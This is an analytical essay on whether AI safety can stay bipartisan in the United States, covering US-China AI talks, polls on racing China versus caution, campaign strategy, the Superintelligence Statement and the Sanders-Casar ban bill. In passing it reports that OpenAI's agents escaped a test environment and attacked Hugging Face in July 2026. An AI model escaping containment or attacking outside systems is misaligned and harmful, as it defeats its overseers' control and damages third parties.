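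The Cold War is the best evidence that bipartisan hostility toward a rival doesn't rule out agreements with it. American politicians of both parties regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy, and the Senate still approved treaties with it. But those treaties limited weapons that both countries already had in large numbers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI talks are complicated because America leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side may then expect to gain more from continuing to compete than from stopping.

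### Does a foreign threat unite the parties?

Some scholars think that a dangerous rival makes Americans less divided. If they are right, competition with China could reduce the party conflict that makes American promises unreliable. Rachel Myrick tested this idea with three kinds of evidence in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021).

She first used software to measure how differently Republicans and Democrats spoke in Congress about countries that had triggered security crises for the United States. In earlier decades, there was some sign that crises brought the parties closer, but that pattern has disappeared, and many recent crises have coincided with more partisan language. She then found that the gap between the parties in Gallup's presidential approval figures narrowed during crises, but only slightly and briefly.

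Myrick also ran an experiment on 2,500 Americans in June 2019. A fifth of them read nothing, and the rest read a summary of real intelligence findings about the threat from China. Some versions named nonpartisan experts as the source and others named the Trump administration. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that China threatened the United States.

When experts gave the warning, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was about a third as large as in the group that read nothing. When Trump gave the same warning, the gap was twice as large as in that group, because the warning alarmed Republicans but not Democrats. Neither version significantly reduced people's dislike of the other party.

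Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Republicans and Democrats, adding a version that named the Biden administration. This time, support for tougher policies toward China rose in both parties, whoever gave the warning. The researchers attribute the change to the consensus that had formed since 2019, which gave people less reason to treat a warning about China as partisan. Dislike of the other party again did not fall.

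In the later experiment, Republicans and Democrats moved closer to agreement, but the policies they moved toward included less trade and less scientific exchange with China. The US and Chinese governments have discussed sharing methods for testing advanced models, which is a form of scientific exchange. Neither experiment included a question about an AI agreement, so respondents might have made an exception for one that reduced a danger to Americans.

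### Experiments on AI and China

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, reports an experiment that comes closer to the question. Researchers showed Americans different messages about an arms race with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI or work harder to cooperate. Most of the messages had little effect on the answers. A warning about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, but did not noticeably raise support for cooperation. The researchers thought longer articles or videos might work better than short messages. The experiment also took place years before ChatGPT made AI familiar.

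*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge packages of rules whose features vary at random. Across seven countries, including the United States and China, respondents on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. Support for regulating AI in general was higher in China, Britain and the United States than in the other four.

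These findings suggest that public hostility to international rules need not be an obstacle in either country. But the results on international rules combine all seven countries, and the experiment did not test how people respond when told that a rival might gain. An American might prefer international rules in the abstract but reject the same rules after hearing that China would benefit.

### Do voters want to race?

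In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute survey of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. When asked what the United States should do with its advantage in AI, half of respondents wanted to use it to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to outpace China.

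The institute campaigns for caution, and its wording favored the careful approach. It described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents who feared China had a reason to choose it.

Fox News has no such agenda, and its December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters had a similar result. Eight in ten favoured careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group wanted caution, though Republicans were more willing than Democrats to move fast. Republicans also gave more weight to competition with China in the later AP-NORC poll.

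In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter AI regulation even if it might give China the lead in AI, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A March survey found that more people supported safeguards on AI than believed America should lead China in technology, according to Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. A coalition of artists' groups that wants limits on AI paid for the March survey.

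Voters appear more supportive of racing China on AI when pollsters don't ask them to give anything up. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competition for dominance. People who were more familiar with AI applications also considered American leadership more important, so support for racing might grow as more people use them. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead. Americans were three times as likely to say that China was ahead in AI as to say that the United States was, so their caution does not seem to depend on believing that their country has already won.

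Many people probably want both American leadership and strict rules, and would choose the rules if they had to pick one. But none of these polls described a treaty. A voter who accepts slower progress in return for safety at home might still object to giving a foreign government a say in the rules.

Some Republican strategists concluded after the 2026 midterms that the race with China had been a poor campaign message. Miller and colleagues quote the lobbyist Greta Joynes as saying that "beat China" had not resonated "at all in places that it really needed to". She is the only Republican they name as saying so, and lobbyists for technology companies have a reason to blame the message rather than the companies. The local disputes over electricity bills and data centres also gave voters little reason to think about China. Still, her judgment fits the polls, in which only a minority prefer racing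 China whenever the alternative is caution.

Politicians seem more committed to the AI race with China than voters are. A president could have public support for restraint and still lack the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty.

### What the talks have produced

American and Chinese officials have kept talking about AI through all of this.

| Date | Meeting | What officials announced |
|---|---|---|
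| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva, under Biden | A first round of government talks on AI risk, with no agreement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A plan for talks between their governments on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
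| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI |

The 2024 US-China statement on nuclear launch decisions was narrow, but both governments published it. Neither had to give up anything, since neither had proposed letting a computer decide on a launch. The statement also came after Trump had won the election, and a later president could drop it without breaking any law.

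The 2026 dialogue is more ambitious. The White House announced it on 25 September and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

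In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains that the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. American companies have no general federal duty to report such incidents, so US participation may depend on a law that Congress has not passed.

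The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added the understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That covers much more than nuclear weapons, but he did not define a major action. China's state news agency reported a more general call from Xi to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

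These steps all leave both countries free to build whatever AI systems they like. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution is more hopeful and says even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The talks continued even though Washington had issued the chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

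### Did a hawkish president make the talks possible?

Talks of this kind did not require a hawkish president. Although Republicans usually portrayed Democrats as soft on China, Biden's officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva, and Biden obtained the statement on nuclear weapons. The September talks were the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), so he was resuming talks that Biden had started.

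Trump is also an imperfect example of a hawk. He is known for tariffs on China, but he allowed the H200 sales that many in Congress opposed. In September he said he was reluctant to add new AI safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance may have limited the talks, even as his reputation as a hawk protected him from attack at home.

Other causes could explain the renewed talks. Trump and Xi were already meeting repeatedly to preserve a trade truce, which gave officials regular occasions to discuss AI. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made an incident channel look more useful, though the two presidents had already agreed to hold talks by then.

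A hawkish reputation helps a president most when he must persuade doubtful senators to accept a concession. Trump has not had to do this, because he has not asked the Senate to approve an AI agreement with China and the steps agreed so far do not limit what American companies may build. His reputation would matter much more if he proposed a limit on training advanced models and had to defend it to Moolenaar and the other members of Congress who want to keep American chips out of China.

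## Can a mass campaign on AI risk avoid becoming one party's cause?

Designing a campaign carefully can lower the risk that it becomes one party's cause, but probably cannot remove that risk. Campaigners control their own demands, allies and tactics, but not what President Trump or Democratic strategists say about AI, and most voters hear far more from politicians than from campaigners.

Jeffrey Heninger, drawing on his history of American environmentalism, advises activists above all to find allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think tank analysts. He thinks it was natural for environmentalists to work with Al Gore, but that they should also have courted rising Republicans. He also warns against abandoning a party once division begins. In 1995, after Republicans had won the House, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, so environmentalists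 might still have persuaded the others to listen.

Heninger warns against relying too much on one movement's history. He compares AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not decided what to think. That comparison fits less well now that Trump and many Democratic candidates have taken opposing positions on AI.

### Keeping to one issue

Heninger advises activists to avoid taking positions on unrelated subjects, because more people agree with them about one issue than about five. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes the same case with a hypothetical astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth and then posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to doubt that she believed her own warning. The essay accepts that limits on AI require politics, such as treaties and rules on computing power, but recommends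 that safety organisations take no position on anything else and that their public figures keep other causes to themselves.

A movement that avoids siding with one party loses some allies. One reader of an essay on AI risk argued that courting the right had been a mistake, because the left already distrusted AI companies and safety-minded people who avoided the left had joined those companies and helped them race to build AI. The essayist answered that Republicans held power and that several, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, were seriously worried about AI.

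According to Transformer, PauseAI US welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they support its proposed solutions. Members can therefore have different motives while making the same demand.

A campaign with a single demand can still divide the parties if one side dislikes that demand. Before the national parties had said much about AI regulation, Republican local officials already supported it less than Democratic ones did. Keeping to one issue prevents arguments over immigration or abortion from driving Republicans away, but it cannot make regulation more attractive to them.

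### Messengers and organisations for each party

Conservative, religious and military messengers could show Republicans that limits on AI are compatible with their other loyalties. Hawkish senators did something similar for nuclear treaties. Leicht credits Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Marsha Blackburn with leading public opposition to the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. He says PauseAI played a tiny part by comparison, which helped the opposition look genuine.

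A reader replying to Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing administration. He pointed to Trump supporters who helped stop Republican senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land. That example shows that pressure from the right can block a proposal. Passing a new limit on AI would be harder, because conservatives would have to agree on what they wanted.

Messengers from outside politics may also have less influence than the president. If Trump opposed a limit on AI that a retired admiral and several pastors supported, Republican voters would hear conflicting advice. The energy experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook suggests that visible support from some Republicans would weaken the effect of party loyalty, but it did not test whether this holds when a president is opposed.

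Separate organisations for each party avoid some of these problems. Each can use its own side's language and avoid the other side's causes, as Public First's paired committees tried to do in 2026. Their weak point is shared funding. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking money from AI safety donors and readily dismissed advocacy linked to it. Separation can also hide agreement between the parties that would be useful to publicise. In the experiment by Druckman and his colleagues, people paid more attention to an argument's strength when they read that the parties' positions were close together.

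### Narrow coalitions

Leicht would rather build several organisations, each around one group or harm, such as young people, workers or artists worried about copyright. Other causes would find it harder to take over an organisation whose members had joined over one specific harm. If one of these organisations behaved badly, the public would also be less likely to blame AI safety experts, because the organisation would not present itself as part of their movement.

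The harm a campaign emphasizes affects how partisan its coalition becomes, since the parties disagree less about children's online safety than about jobs. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that legislation on children's online safety and chip export controls is the most likely to pass in the new Congress, because both already have bipartisan support.

Campaigning on everyday harms also seems to win elections. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, attributes pro-regulation groups' success in the midterms to campaigns that turned abstract fears about extinction into concerns about jobs, child safety and data centres.

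A narrow coalition may win a law that does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Rules for chatbots that talk to children would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Leicht hopes that narrow groups will strengthen safety advocates politically from one fight to the next, but a parents' organisation has no obvious reason to use its influence to push for a treaty with China.

Heninger's advice about local issues has the same limitation. He notes that local politics is less partisan than national politics, so unusual alliances form more easily. The 2026 votes on data centres support this. But an AI catastrophe would not be a local problem, and Heninger thinks environmentalism became more partisan partly because it turned from local pollution to the global climate.

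### Which messages persuade conservatives?

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show which lines they liked or disliked. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not give the number of participants or name a sponsor. Focus groups are small and cannot represent the country.

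The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a sizable persuasive effect.

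The August script also differed in admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and in replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story.

Engagious recommends discussing present harms first, then the attack, then catastrophe, and proposing rules last. Conservatives responded better to specific measures, such as government testing, incident reporting and a way to switch systems off, than to "more regulation". In the first round, participants supported six such measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe.

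A treaty is a harder test of bipartisan support. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They may have seen it as a way to restrain China. Most Republicans in the Fox News poll preferred to act independently, but that poll did not mention a rival. The evidence of conservative support for an agreement comes from only some of the men in a few groups. The measures also included stricter controls on chip exports, which could attract conservatives but make China less willing to sign.

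Engagious also tested a script praising AI's benefits and found most of the script's arguments weak. It does not report a test in which Trump or another party leader attacked the safety message. Its results suggest that conservatives can accept such a message, but they don't show whether conservatives would keep accepting it if their own leaders opposed it.

### The activist's dilemma

A mass campaign also needs attention, but the tactics that attract attention can reduce support for the campaign. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested this in six experiments on movements that included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump activism. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. They saw these tactics as immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the movement and identified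 with it less.

Even people who agreed with the activists reacted this way. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Liberals likewise became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who held up cars heading to one of Trump's events.

Activists may not expect this. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, who tended to believe that extreme tactics would increase public support. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use such tactics.

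The protest researcher James Ozden objects that the experiments gave moderate and extreme protests equal exposure, whereas extreme protests usually get far more coverage (Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*). Suppose a peaceful march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 4 in every 1,000, gaining 400 supporters. A road blockade that reaches 5 million people and wins over only 1 in 1,000 gains 5,000. If the blockade instead puts off 1 in 1,000, it loses 5,000, and wider coverage increases the loss. Ozden's objection therefore holds only if extreme protest still wins over more people than it puts off.

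The experiments measured support for movements, not the gap in support between parties. A blockade that both Republicans and Democrats dislike could make AI safety unpopular without making it partisan. AI safety would become partisan if leaders of one party used the blockade to discredit the other.

Transformer notes that the broader a movement is, the less control it has over what individuals do in its name. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist. PauseAI, which forbids its members from breaking the law, condemned violence.

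### The Superintelligence Statement

The best-known attempt at a cross-party coalition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

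The text is short enough for people with very different politics to sign. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties. Former members can sign more freely than serving ones because they no longer face primary voters.

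The institute released a poll at the same time, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll supports this claim less well, because the 95% seems to be everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development. People who want some regulation may still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

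In September 2026 the institute brought part of this coalition to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, where Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people. Both wanted more human control over AI and attacked the power of technology companies. But Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from China (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon also wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories (WYSO, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*). Their alliance could support domestic rules, but they disagreed about cooperation with China, which an international agreement needs most.

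Eight days later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which went much further than the statement.

| | Statement, October 2025 | Bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Banned until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Banned permanently |
| Other advanced AI | Not mentioned | Paused until a new federal department sets safety rules |
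| Penalties | None | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | The United States would seek international agreements |
| Leading supporters | Public figures from left and right | Progressive members of Congress |

Someone could sign the statement and oppose the bill without contradiction. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

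The bill also illustrates Leicht's worry about fixed demands. It generally defines advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Leicht's example of an outdated demand was a threshold of about that size. The bill partly addresses this worry by letting the new department's head adjust the figure every year.

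The House and Senate versions of the bill both went to committee. After the midterms, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of its original sponsors, called for putting a pause and a ban at the top of "the Democratic agenda". The most prominent proposal to ban superintelligence had become a progressive bill about a year after Bannon and Rice signed the same statement. Heninger would see a further danger in bringing the bill to a vote and losing, because he thinks failed climate proposals gave opponents something to rally against.

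The statement may not have caused this. Sanders was already worried about AI, and the Hugging Face attack and warnings from company insiders had made the subject urgent. But the coalition behind the statement had no Republican bill to offer instead. The agreement between public figures did not determine which politicians would turn the idea into law.

### Persuading officials without a public campaign

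Private persuasion can also reach several parties. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The essay accepts extinction as a good subject for private meetings but not for a mass campaign. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though the public was hearing more about existential risk. Other news could explain the fall, so the survey does not prove that the messages failed.

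A campaign can persuade many legislators without persuading the leaders who decide what comes to a vote. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Speaker Mike Johnson still left safety to the companies. Advocates who work quietly avoid provoking a public fight, but they have little to offer a leader who turns them down.

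### If the parties divide anyway

The strongest argument against restraint is that safety campaigners may not control whether the parties divide over AI. Democrats made technology companies a target in the midterms without needing a mass movement. ynet reports that they ran 659 advertisements mentioning data centres in the latest election cycle, after running none from 2020 to 2024.

If the parties divide over AI anyway, safety advocates who avoid a mass campaign will leave people with other goals to shape the parties' positions. Democratic strategists want to win elections and AI companies want favourable rules, so neither has much reason to ask whether a policy would make a treaty more credible. Organised safety advocates could at least press Democrats to address catastrophic risk in their bills and look for Republicans willing to support those bills.

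This reply is weaker if the issue can become more partisan than it already is. John Thune is still working on a testing bill with a Democrat, and most Republican voters still want AI regulated. A clumsy campaign could lose that support even though campaigners did not start the division. Heninger makes the same point about climate activists who worked only with Democrats because climate change already seemed partisan, even though it could still become much more so.

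### Two possible mistakes

Advocates must decide whether to mobilize the public before they know whether the parties will divide over AI risk anyway. Mobilizing could cause a division that restraint would have prevented, but holding back could leave them with divided parties and no policy. The table gives invented probabilities of a lasting agreement in each case.

| | Parties stay united unless a campaign divides them | Parties divide anyway |
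|---|---|---|
| Advocates hold back | 30% | 5% |
| Advocates mobilize | 10% | 15% |

A campaign loses 20 points if it mobilizes when the parties would not otherwise have divided, and 10 if it holds back and they divide anyway. Mobilizing is therefore the better bet only if the chance that the parties will divide anyway is more than two-thirds, the point at which the expected losses are equal (⅓ × 20 = ⅔ × 10). Changing a single assumption moves that threshold.

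| Assumption | Mobilizing is better if the chance of division anyway exceeds |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 67% |
| Better campaign design raises the 10% to 20% | 50% |
| Too little time for quiet persuasion lowers the 30% to 15% | 33% |
| A treaty needing 67 senators lowers the 15% to 6% | 95% |

A short deadline favours mobilization in this example because quiet persuasion has less time to work. But mass movements can be slow too. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which took two decades to win a ban and about three more to end slavery, according to Transformer. A short deadline also limits which supporters are useful. Trump can veto laws until January 2029, and any treaty before then would need his signature, so a campaign that recruited only Democrats would have little influence over an agreement in the next two years.

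Laws and treaties usually need votes from the other party, so partisan division does them more immediate damage than it does an informal understanding between two presidents. The content of the agreement also matters. A ban on superintelligence is simple enough for a mass movement to demand for years, while training limits that officials must revise as the technology changes are harder to campaign for. A movement attached to an existing limit could also make revising it more difficult.
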